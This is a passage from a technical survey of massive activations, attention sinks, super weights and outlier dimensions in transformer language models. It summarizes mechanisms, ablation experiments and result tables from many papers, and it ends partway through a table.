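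Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, had already suggested that gpt-oss-20b still relies on massive activations at the start of the text. They point out that the extra attention score has no learned value vector, so it can absorb attention but cannot add anything to the output. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when the developer MiniMax added such a score to its own model, the first token still received substantial attention in several heads.

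Averaging over layers probably does not explain the conflict, because Chen and colleagues found that the peak in gpt-oss-20b persists across many consecutive layers. Qiu and colleagues may have examined the larger model, or their inputs may have lacked the special token that marks the beginning of a text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input included that token. Until someone resolves the difference, Qwen3-Next and the linear-attention models are better evidence that one pattern can occur without the other.

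### Surveys from later in 2026

For the main analysis in their May 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues ran 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, and recorded the largest values. They report that 20 of the 24 have massive activations under Sun and colleagues' definition, but this count may be slightly too high. For two of the 20, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, the reported peaks and medians give ratios of only about 59 and 742, below the required 1,000, although another layer might meet the threshold.

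The peaks differ enormously between families. The largest was 696,320, in Gemma3-27B-it, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached only 132. Within most families, larger models had higher peaks, but these differences were much smaller. Peaks also rose with longer training in four checkpoints of the Ling-mini model, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, had peak activations 14 to 23 times lower than standard models of similar total size. This comparison used two pairs of models, whose training may also have differed. The design does not remove massive activations, since Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model and has values above 1,000.

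Three of the four Qwen3.5 models fail the test for massive activations. They combine linear attention with occasional full (standard softmax) attention layers, which have output gates. Su, Sun and colleagues studied this design in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (August 2026) and found that the pattern remains in a weaker form. They followed the token that attracts the most attention and recorded its largest value at each layer. In ten research models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, this value peaked immediately before a full-attention layer in at least 99.4 percent of cases.

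With more full-attention layers, the values stayed high between the peaks, approaching the long plateau of an ordinary transformer. Su and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H. When they added output gates to the full-attention layers of a 340-million-parameter model, the peaks shrank sharply but did not disappear. Whether such a model has massive activations therefore depends on whether we define them by a minimum size or by their characteristic pattern across layers.

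Neither survey tests for outlier dimensions. Chen and colleagues distinguish their maximum from a coordinate that stays large across many tokens, and Su and colleagues mainly track the tokens that attract attention. The low peaks in Qwen3.5 therefore don't show whether it has an outlier dimension like the one in Qwen3-Next.

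## How massive activations form and create attention sinks

Massive activations usually appear within one or two early layers, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and disappear near the end. They barely depend on the text. In 2024, Sun and colleagues recorded the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B across 100 texts. The averages were 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Magnitudes are larger in other models, reaching 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

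"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" tested whether models need their massive activations by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the network run as usual. In LLaMA2-13B, setting two of them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 71.9 to 37.5 percent. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing four made perplexity overflow to infinity. Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages was also harmless, and in LLaMA2-13B it left perplexity at 4.88 and accuracy at 71.9 percent.

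The massive activations therefore carry almost no information about the particular text, but later layers depend on them. They work like a bias, a constant that a network adds whatever its input. Sun and colleagues argued that attention needs this bias. Once the massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them, and those tokens' value vectors add nearly the same vector at every position.

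They tested the idea by training a small GPT-2 model in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. Putting an extra learned token at the start of every text did not prevent massive activations.

### How the spike enters and leaves the stream

In March 2026, a different team, Sun, Canziani and colleagues, explained where massive activations come from. They compared the residual stream with the output of each block in Llama and Qwen models, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks.

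One or two early "step-up" blocks add the extreme values. The residual stream is a running sum, so these values stay there until "step-down" blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, the step-up block is block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, and the step-down block is block 62. Qwen3 8B has one step-up block, number 14 of 72, and two step-down blocks, numbers 70 and 72.

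### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

Feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. Let h be the normalized input and let gᵢ and uᵢ be the two reading vectors of neuron i. With W as the output matrix, the block adds the following to coordinate k of the stream:

yₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ·h) · (uᵢ·h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

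SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in the step-up block of Llama 2 7B, SiLU changed the gate readings gᵢ·h of spike tokens fairly little. If we ignore this change, the output simplifies as follows.

1. Without SiLU, yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Wₖᵢ (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h). This is a quadratic form hᵀUₖh, with Uₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ.
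2. Only the symmetric part of Uₖ matters, because hᵀUₖh = hᵀUₖᵀh. We can therefore write yₖ ≈ hᵀSₖh, with Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2.
3. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors. If these are sₘ, with length 1 and eigenvalues λₘ, then hᵀSₖh = Σₘ λₘ (sₘ·h)².
4. On the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue is far larger than the others. Calling it λₖ and its eigenvector s gives yₖ ≈ λₖ (s·h)².
5. RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, if we fold its gains into the weights. If θ is the angle between h and s, then s·h = √d · cos θ, and yₖ ≈ λₖ · d · cos²θ.

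The paper prints the last expression as λ√d · cos θ, without the square, but the squared form follows from the previous step.

With d = 4,096, as in Llama 2 7B, a token in a random direction has a cos²θ of about 1/4,096, so the block adds about λₖ. For a token with cos θ = 0.8, the block adds 2,621 times λₖ. An eigenvalue of 1 would therefore be enough to produce a spike of the size seen in that model, but only in tokens that point close to s.

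The spiking coordinates have nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together. The ratio between two of their values is the ratio of their eigenvalues, so it stays almost fixed across tokens.

### Super weights

The large eigenvalues come from a few neurons that have very large entries in the output matrix W at the spiking coordinates and whose two reading vectors, gᵢ and uᵢ, are nearly parallel. If uᵢ = c · gᵢ, neuron i contributes c · Wₖᵢ · gᵢgᵢᵀ to Uₖ. This matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, c · Wₖᵢ · |gᵢ|², with an eigenvector along gᵢ, so the size of the spike is proportional to Wₖᵢ.

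Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already identified such entries, called super weights, in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They found that removing just one could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to guessing. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, some of them larger, did little damage, according to Apple's summary of the work, *The Super Weight*. A super weight can be located in one pass through the model. A spike in the output of W identifies its row, and a spike in the input to W identifies its column.

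Apple's published index of super weights matches the other measurements. For Llama 2 7B, it lists a single super weight, in row 2533 and column 7890 of the second layer's output matrix. Coordinate 2533 is one of the two with massive activations in this model, and these activations appear in the second layer. For Llama 2 13B, the super weight is in row 4743 of the fourth layer's output matrix, matching the coordinate and layer that Sun and colleagues reported in 2024.

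Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Removing the weights at the published positions raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in all five models they tried, including by a factor of 4,400 in OLMo-7B. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the effect does not occur in all language models. However, they did not look for activation spikes in those five models, so they may have removed the wrong weights. The derivation above also suggests that a large entry of W has no effect unless its neuron responds strongly.

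In mixture-of-experts models, the counterpart is the "super expert", an individual feed-forward block with extreme outputs. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found two in gpt-oss-20b. Their outputs peak on the first token, at 43,008 in layer 6 and 54,272 in layer 17. The layer 6 peak matches the maximum that Chen and colleagues recorded in this model's residual stream. The larger layer 17 output did not raise that maximum, which is consistent with it cancelling the earlier spike.

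### Why nearly any first token spikes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text and checked whether it spiked. In all seven models, more than 98 percent did, including 31,887 of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B. The tokens that did not spike were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random initial values. The tokens that spiked at the start rarely did so at later positions.

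Position matters because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so softmax sets that attention weight to exactly 1 in every head. Its attention output is therefore its normalized vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. This matrix is the sum, over heads, of the product of each head's value and output matrices. Later tokens receive a mixture that depends on the text. Training must have shaped the early weights to move most first tokens toward s, because a fixed matrix does not necessarily send different inputs in similar directions.

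Periods and line breaks also develop massive activations, but through a different mechanism. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the gain vectors of the early normalization layers, which makes their normalized vectors unusually long. As a result, each of these tokens attends mostly to itself in several early heads, much like a first token, which can attend only to itself.

### From spike to attention sink

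The next normalization layer turns the spike into a vector that is almost the same for every spike token. In LLaMA2-7B, the two large values average 2,557 and −1,507. If the other 4,094 coordinates are around 0.2, the root mean square of the vector is about 46, so the two large values become 55 and −33, and the others shrink to about 0.004. In an ordinary token, normalized coordinates have a typical size of 1. Changing each of the small coordinates by 1 before normalization would turn the vector by only about 1 degree. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that different spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B had cosine similarities close to 1 after the step-up block, although they had differed before it.

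The key of a spike token is therefore nearly the same combination of two or three columns of the key matrix, whatever the text. In some heads, the queries of other tokens are closer to this key than to ordinary keys, so the spike token always gets a higher score and becomes an attention sink. In other heads, the queries match ordinary keys at least as well, and no sink forms.

A sink is useful because softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to read still has to attend to something. A token with a constant, predictable value vector is a safe choice. Fine-tuned models still depend on the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set the first token's whole vector to zero at the input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, in every layer after the spike. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 53.8 to 27.7 percent, close to the 25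 percent expected from guessing.

Direct interventions support the claim that massive activations create attention sinks, at least in some models. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) clamped three coordinates with massive activations in Llama-3-8B, and the sink disappeared. GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, which use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, create their sinks in some other way.

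### One layer and one coordinate

Two later papers propose narrower sources for the spike. In May 2026, Shi and colleagues attributed it to a single layer in each of ten models. Like the March paper, they identify layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, they identify only layer 4, whereas the March paper found step-up blocks in layers 4 and 5.

Shi and colleagues also examined the normalization layer before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's largest coordinates coincide with unusually large gains in layer 7, so normalization amplifies this token more than others before it reaches the feed-forward block. Removing the normalization shrank the spike but did not eliminate it. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. This result weakens the single-layer explanation, because other blocks can evidently start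 a spike, even if they do not sustain it.

In October 2026, Mao, Chen and colleagues traced the spike to one coordinate of the step-up block's input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*). In one example, its value on the first token was 8.8, and no other coordinate exceeded 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors, the output contained massive activations if they moved the largest value to coordinate 894, but not if they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They found a gating coordinate in all six models they studied. The gating coordinate doesn't have to spike itself, and in LLaMA-2-7B, where it is coordinate 310, it does not.

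Mao and colleagues also dispute the assumption that SiLU leaves the gate readings of spike tokens nearly unchanged. They measured the cosine similarity between the readings before and after SiLU, which would be 1 if SiLU had no effect. It was 0.97 in LLaMA-2-7B but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They judge that the assumption roughly holds in only one of the six models they tested.

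Their own derivation does not need it. Let the input have the value x at the gating coordinate i and fixed values elsewhere. As x grows, the gate reading of neuron j approaches gⱼᵢ · x, where gⱼᵢ is its weight on that coordinate. SiLU passes this reading on if it is positive and removes it if it is negative. For large positive x, the block's output is therefore approximately

y ≈ x² · Σⱼ max(gⱼᵢ, 0) · uⱼᵢ · wⱼ

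where wⱼ is column j of the output matrix. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column accounts for almost the entire sum, and its large entries lie on the coordinates that spike. In LLaMA-2-7B there are two such columns, one of which is 7890, the column of Apple's super weight.

Both derivations lead to a quadratic amplifier that runs through a few neurons, so they disagree less than they seem to. The similarity test covers thousands of neurons, but the March derivation only requires SiLU to have little effect in the few that write the spike. The October version is an improvement because it explains why the sign of the input matters. The quadratic form gives the same output for h and −h, but a real SwiGLU block does not. The gating coordinate has to be strongly positive in three of the six models and strongly negative in the other three.

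The evidence that this coordinate controls the sink is weaker. Mao and colleagues overwrote it on the first token of ten sentences in LLaMA-3.2-1B and measured the average attention to that token in the next layer. The average was 0.89 at the coordinate's normal value of 8.8 and stayed there for every value down to −2.5, including zero. It fell to 0.46 only below about −7.5. A large positive value is therefore not necessary for the sink, although a large negative one disrupts it. The 0.46 is hard to interpret because first tokens of short texts get a lot of attention anyway. In a ten-token sentence, even attention would give an average of 0.29.

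### Sinks without spikes, and spikes without sinks

The experiments so far used finished models. To test whether spikes and sinks depend on each other during training, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, most of them on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives, on average, more than 30 percent of the attention.

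| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU, heads of dimension 128) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
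| Heads of dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

SwiGLU's quadratic amplifier creates spikes efficiently, but other components can create them too. GELU blocks, an older design in which neurons do not multiply two readings, produced spikes almost as large. Models with purely linear feed-forward blocks, or with none at all, still reached values above 600, but built them up gradually over several layers.

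Normalization has a stronger effect. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much the block can add to the stream. This reduced the largest activation to 520 but barely changed the sink ratio. A variant that normalizes only queries and keys on the input side (QKNorm) reduced the largest activation to 92, too small to count as massive. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a bounded function that acts on each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate cannot shrink the others. It cut the largest activation to 153 but raised the sink ratio to 61 percent. These models still used the first token as a sink, with no loss in perplexity, so attention sinks do not require massive activations.

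This is compatible with Li's result. Llama-3-8B's sink came to depend on massive activations during training, so removing them from the finished model removes the sink. A model that cannot form massive activations during training develops its sink in a different way.

Head dimension, the number of coordinates in each query and key, mattered more for sinks. Reducing it from 128 to 8 cut the sink ratio to 4.1 percent. The number of heads stayed the same, so the smaller heads also reduced total attention capacity. When the researchers held total capacity constant by using 512 heads of dimension 8, the ratio was still only 11 percent. They suggest that small heads leave too little room to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys.

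Input-dependent gates reduce both sinks and spikes. Such a gate multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current token, so it can switch the head off without the head attending to a sink. With one gate per head, the sink ratio fell to 6.4 percent and the largest activation to 186. A learned gate that was constant across inputs had little effect on sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that gating suppressed both patterns in Pythia-410M. These results support the view that sinks substitute for an off switch, and fit the earlier success of the extra key and value in GPT-2.

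The strongest evidence that spikes can occur without sinks comes from models trained to predict only tokens at positions 1,024 to 4,096. Their largest activation was ten times the baseline, but their sink ratio fell to 13 percent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and these models were never trained to predict tokens at such early positions. The same heads might show sinks in longer texts. The evidence for sinks without spikes is stronger because it comes from models trained on both short and long contexts.

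### What training contributes

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, limits the size of the spike. Without it, the largest activation in the 7B experiments more than tripled, to 12,275, while the sink ratio and prediction quality got worse. This is consistent with the role of normalization, because once a spike dominates its token's vector, further growth hardly changes the normalized vector that enters the next block.

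*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* studies this effect in more detail, mainly in a model with 51 million parameters. The massive activation grows early in training, peaks and then declines. Stronger weight decay makes the peak earlier and lower. The peak's height is roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is now the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. The 7B experiments are consistent with a late decline. When training doubled to 200 billion tokens, the largest activation dropped from 3,818 to 1,848, even though the sink ratio rose to 63 percent.

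The paper also builds on a proposal by Chen et al. (2026) that attention sinks cause massive activations, the reverse of the usual explanation. Many later tokens attend to a sink, so the sink receives gradients (the signals training uses to adjust each weight) from all of them. The backward pass through a normalization layer divides a token's gradient by the root mean square of its vector, so making the vector ten times larger makes the gradient about ten times smaller. Chen et al. propose that massive activations grow because they reduce the gradients at the sink in this way. They weakened the gradients passing through the value vectors, which suppressed massive activations while sinks persisted.

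Sinks may encourage spikes during training, and the finished model may then use the spikes to produce its sinks, so causation can run in both directions. Spikes also seem closely connected to attention in the hybrid models of Su and colleagues. Among the eight tokens of their example text, only tokens that served as attention sinks had pronounced spikes.

None of these explanations accounts for why spikes align with coordinate axes. If the output matrix column that writes a spike pointed in any other direction, RMSNorm would still turn the result into a nearly constant vector, and attention could still use it as a sink. Mao and colleagues also leave open why training selects one input coordinate as the gate. The particular axes appear to depend on chance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compared the sink token's three largest coordinates across three training runs of Pythia-410m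 with different random seeds and found no overlap. In the standard run, these were coordinates 357, 130 and 966, which had become the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

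## What outlier dimensions encode and what happens when they are removed

Massive activations act as constants, and models keep working when we replace them with their averages. Outlier dimensions are harder to interpret, because their values vary from token to token and could carry information about the text. Researchers have linked them to a token's position, its frequency in the training data, the answer to a task, and a general preference for common words. Much of the evidence comes from setting these dimensions to zero and measuring how much the model's performance drops.

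### Disabling 48 parameters in BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) removed outlier dimensions from BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. BERT applies LayerNorm after a block adds its output to the stream, not before the block reads from it. This LayerNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias, so setting both to zero for one coordinate makes the layer's output zero at that coordinate on every token.

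Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381. Disabling both in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The table shows the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) for BERT and related models. The last column shows the average loss when the same number of ordinary coordinates are disabled instead, over 1,000 random choices.

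| Model | Parameters set to zero | Loss, intact | Loss without outliers | Loss without random coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

Removing outlier dimensions from RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, raises perplexity from about 7 to 2,600. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 gain-and-bias pairs with the largest biases in BERT-base, wherever they occurred, the loss rose only to 3.42. Disabling the same coordinate in every layer did more damage, so parameter magnitude alone does not explain the effect.

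They also fine-tuned BERT-base on eight language-understanding tasks and then disabled the two coordinates. Accuracy on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell by 27.9 points from 84.1. The sentence-similarity score fell by 44.1 points from 88.8. Disabling a random pair of coordinates changed no score by more than 1.1 points. The two outliers mattered for different tasks. Disabling coordinate 308 alone lowered the sentence-similarity score by 23.4 points and the grammaticality score by 2.2, while disabling 381 alone lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2.

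Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the test on five fine-tuned copies of BERT-base. Average MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5 to 58.4 percent when they removed the two outlier dimensions, and stayed at 84.5 percent when they removed two random dimensions instead.

Fine-tuning the model after disabling the outliers avoids most of the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two coordinates in BERT-base before fine-tuning, the model lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the task.

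Results in other architectures were mixed. Disabling two coordinates raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In a 770-million-parameter GPT-2, disabling one coordinate raised it only from 3.0 to 3.2. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust, but the GPT-2 test was also milder. GPT-2 has no LayerNorm at the end of a layer, so they zeroed the feed-forward weights that write to the coordinate, while the embeddings and attention blocks could still write to it. Disabling six coordinates at once multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by more than 300.

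### Why damage does not prove information

Setting an outlier dimension to zero removes any information in its variation. It also removes a constant that later weights may use as a bias and changes how normalization scales every other coordinate.

The toy vector from the discussion of kurtosis, with one outlier of 100 among 999 coordinates of noise, shows how large the scaling effect can be. Its root mean square is 3.3, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.3. If we zero the outlier, the root mean square drops to 1 and the ordinary coordinates enter the next block 3.3 times larger. Queries and keys both grow by this factor, so attention scores grow 11-fold. If two tokens' scores originally differed by 1, the ratio of their attention weights rises from 2.7 to about 60,000. This happens even if the outlier was 100 on every token and carried no information. Qiu and colleagues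 prove a related bound, in which a larger outlier lowers the maximum size of the normalized vector when the outlier's own gain is small.

The problem also affects ablations of other components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared several ways of removing attention heads and found that zeroing them changed the length of the residual stream vector the most. Removing one head in the last layer could shorten the vector by around 5 percent, compared with 70 percent for removing the toy outlier from its vector.

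Mean ablation avoids most of this by replacing a value with its average over a reference set of texts, so later blocks still receive the usual constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zeroing as the more aggressive method because it can push later components outside the range of inputs they normally receive. Suppose the toy outlier varies between 90 and 110. Replacing it with 100 changes the scale of the other coordinates by at most about 9 percent, while still removing any information the variation could carry about the text.

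Replacing an activation with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing was significantly less damaging in image-recognition networks, probably because many channels in those networks are zero on most images. For an outlier dimension, however, zero is far from typical. A single mean can also be wrong for a coordinate that is moderately large on most tokens and extreme on the first, like coordinate 1423 in Qwen3-235B. Such a coordinate would need separate means for the first token and the rest.

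Another control is to zero the dimension but prevent LayerNorm from rescaling the others in response. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used this kind of control to study backup heads, which are attention heads that become more active when others are removed. It recorded the scale that every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small used in the intact model, then reused those scales while removing heads. The backup heads' response was 81 percent as large as when the scales could change, so rescaling had caused about a fifth of it. The same control would show how much of the loss in BERT comes from rescaling.

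In their removal experiments, Kovaleva, Puccetti and their colleagues set outlier dimensions to zero. Together with the random controls, these experiments show that a trained model depends on its outlier dimensions having roughly their usual values, but not that those values carry information. Models also depend on massive activations, but only as constants. Claims about what outlier dimensions encode therefore need other evidence.

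### Token position

BERT and RoBERTa learn a position vector for each position in the text and add it to the token's embedding at the input. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced outliers to these position vectors. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 has the largest value in every token's vector, and coordinate 77 has the smallest in 88 percent of them. Puccetti and colleagues identified the same two coordinates as RoBERTa's outliers. Coordinate 588 is the largest entry in 99.8 percent of the position vectors from the fourth onward.

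Luo and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector. They measured each coordinate's contribution as the absolute value of its weight times its activation, and the outliers contributed the most. This is weak evidence that the outliers encode position, because the measure favors large activations. The classifier also had no bias term, so it could have used any large constant coordinate as a bias. Such a coordinate would score highly without carrying any information about position.

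In a stronger test, they trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position vectors and one without. Only the model with position vectors developed outliers. But the model without them could not tell word order, and its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the other model. Outliers may fail to appear in any model that learns so little. When Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium model, its outlier gains and biases began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall.

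Outlier dimensions do not always require position vectors. LLaMA2 has outlier dimensions even though it adds no position vectors to its residual stream. It encodes position by rotating queries and keys inside attention.

Luo and colleagues also zeroed the outliers in vectors they had already extracted from the models, then trained sentiment classifiers on the edited vectors. Accuracy on three datasets changed by at most 0.5 points. Unlike the BERT Busters test, this method leaves the model's own computation intact. The small change shows that a sentiment classifier does not need whatever information the outliers contain, which fits the view that most of the damage from removing them in BERT comes from disrupting later layers.

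### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of BERT's outliers on a token correlates with how often that token occurs in the training data. The correlation was much higher than for random coordinates, so these values vary with the input. For coordinate 381, the correlation peaked in the middle layers, where removing the coordinate also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removal hurt prediction most in the late ones, so token frequency does not fully explain why removing it does damage.

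Attention offers a better explanation of the damage. Many of BERT's heads send most of their attention to punctuation and to special tokens such as the separator between sentences. In the example that Puccetti and colleagues plot, this pattern disappears when the outliers are removed. Across 1,500 texts, tokens with larger outlier values also tended to receive more attention. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the damaged model can no longer focus on special tokens. That would match Dettmers and colleagues' finding that zeroing outliers halved the largest attention weights.

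To test whether frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on different versions of the data. The table gives MNLI accuracy in percent before and after removing the most damaging outlier.

| Training data | Intact | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after each sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| A separator only every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
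| Separators after each sentence, many common tokens replaced with random rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Puccetti and colleagues conclude that skewed token frequencies contribute to outliers. The third model supports this, although they acknowledge that it was worse overall and so had less performance to lose. The second model is evidence against their conclusion, because the damage grew from 12.7 to 31.8 points even though its data contained about a tenth as many separators, which are normally very common tokens. They suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one. With one training run for each version, we can't rule out chance.

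Puccetti and colleagues also found outliers in a Vision Transformer, which classifies images. Removing two coordinates lowered its accuracy from 92.5 to 84.9 percent on a task with 100 categories, but by only 0.1 points on one with ten. This model processes image patches and has no vocabulary, so word frequency cannot explain its outliers. The researchers found no outliers in two models trained on proteins and audio, which they attribute to the models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens.

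### Labels learned in fine-tuning

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested directly whether outlier dimensions contain information about a task. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks. In each fine-tuned model, they took the coordinate with the highest variance and classified sentences by whether its value was above or below a threshold. This requires no ablation, so changes in normalization can't affect the result.

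In GPT-2, the threshold classified movie reviews as positive or not with 91.7 percent accuracy, compared with 91.8 percent for the whole model. Using the threshold instead of the whole model lowered the average over the five tasks from 81.9 to 79.7 percent. A single coordinate also did fairly well in ALBERT, where the average fell from 85.4 to 80.1 percent, but much worse in BERT (83.6 to 69.4) and RoBERTa (88.2 to 71.2).

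Rudman and colleagues include Pythia-410M among the models whose outliers encode task knowledge, but not Pythia-70M. The two models' average scores fell by similar amounts, from 84.7 to 75.0 percent for Pythia-410M and from 76.2 to 65.8 percent for Pythia-70M. Pythia-410M lost nothing on one task and 24 points on another.

These results show that a label can end up in an outlier dimension, but fine-tuning may have put it there. Training on a two-class task pushes the two classes apart, and any coordinate that overlaps with the direction between them can then separate them. In GPT-2, the average variance of the largest outlier rose from 619 before fine-tuning to 3,512 after it. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier did far better than the largest on one task. One control would be to apply the same threshold to random directions in the fine-tuned vectors. If those performed about as well, the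 result would reflect how widely the label had spread rather than a special role for the axes.

### A default preference for common words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, give the most specific account of what outliers do. Their account applies to the last layer, where they count a coordinate as an outlier if its median magnitude is in the top 1 percent of all values. Most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers, so they may have a different role from outliers that persist through the network.

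If c is the final vector and uₜ is the unembedding matrix's row for token t, the score of that token is

scoreₜ = Σᵢ cᵢ · uₜᵢ

Each token's score is a sum over coordinates, so it splits exactly into a part from the outliers and a part from the other coordinates. An outlier is always large, so it adds a nearly fixed amount to each token's score, and that amount depends on the token's entry at that coordinate. Macocco and colleagues found that these entries correlate with word frequency much more strongly at many outlier coordinates than at ordinary ones.

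In Pythia-12B, 36 outlier dimensions together add about 5 to the score of "the", which is comparable to what the other 5,084 coordinates contribute when the model predicts words like "the". Softmax exponentiates scores, so an extra 5 multiplies the odds of "the" by about 150 relative to a token whose score the outliers don't change.

To predict a rarer word, the model could change the outliers' contribution or outweigh it with the other coordinates. Macocco and colleagues tested this with words such as "States", which the model predicts as often without the outliers as with them. When Pythia-12B chose "States", correctly or not, the outliers still favored "the" by about 5, but the other coordinates added even more to the score of "States". The outliers thus provide a default guess, which the rest of the vector overrides when the context favors another word.

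To see the effect on predictions, Macocco and colleagues gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words and had them predict the next token. The table shows the results with all coordinates, without the outliers, and with only the outliers.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without outliers | Different tokens predicted, intact | Without outliers | Outliers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
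| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
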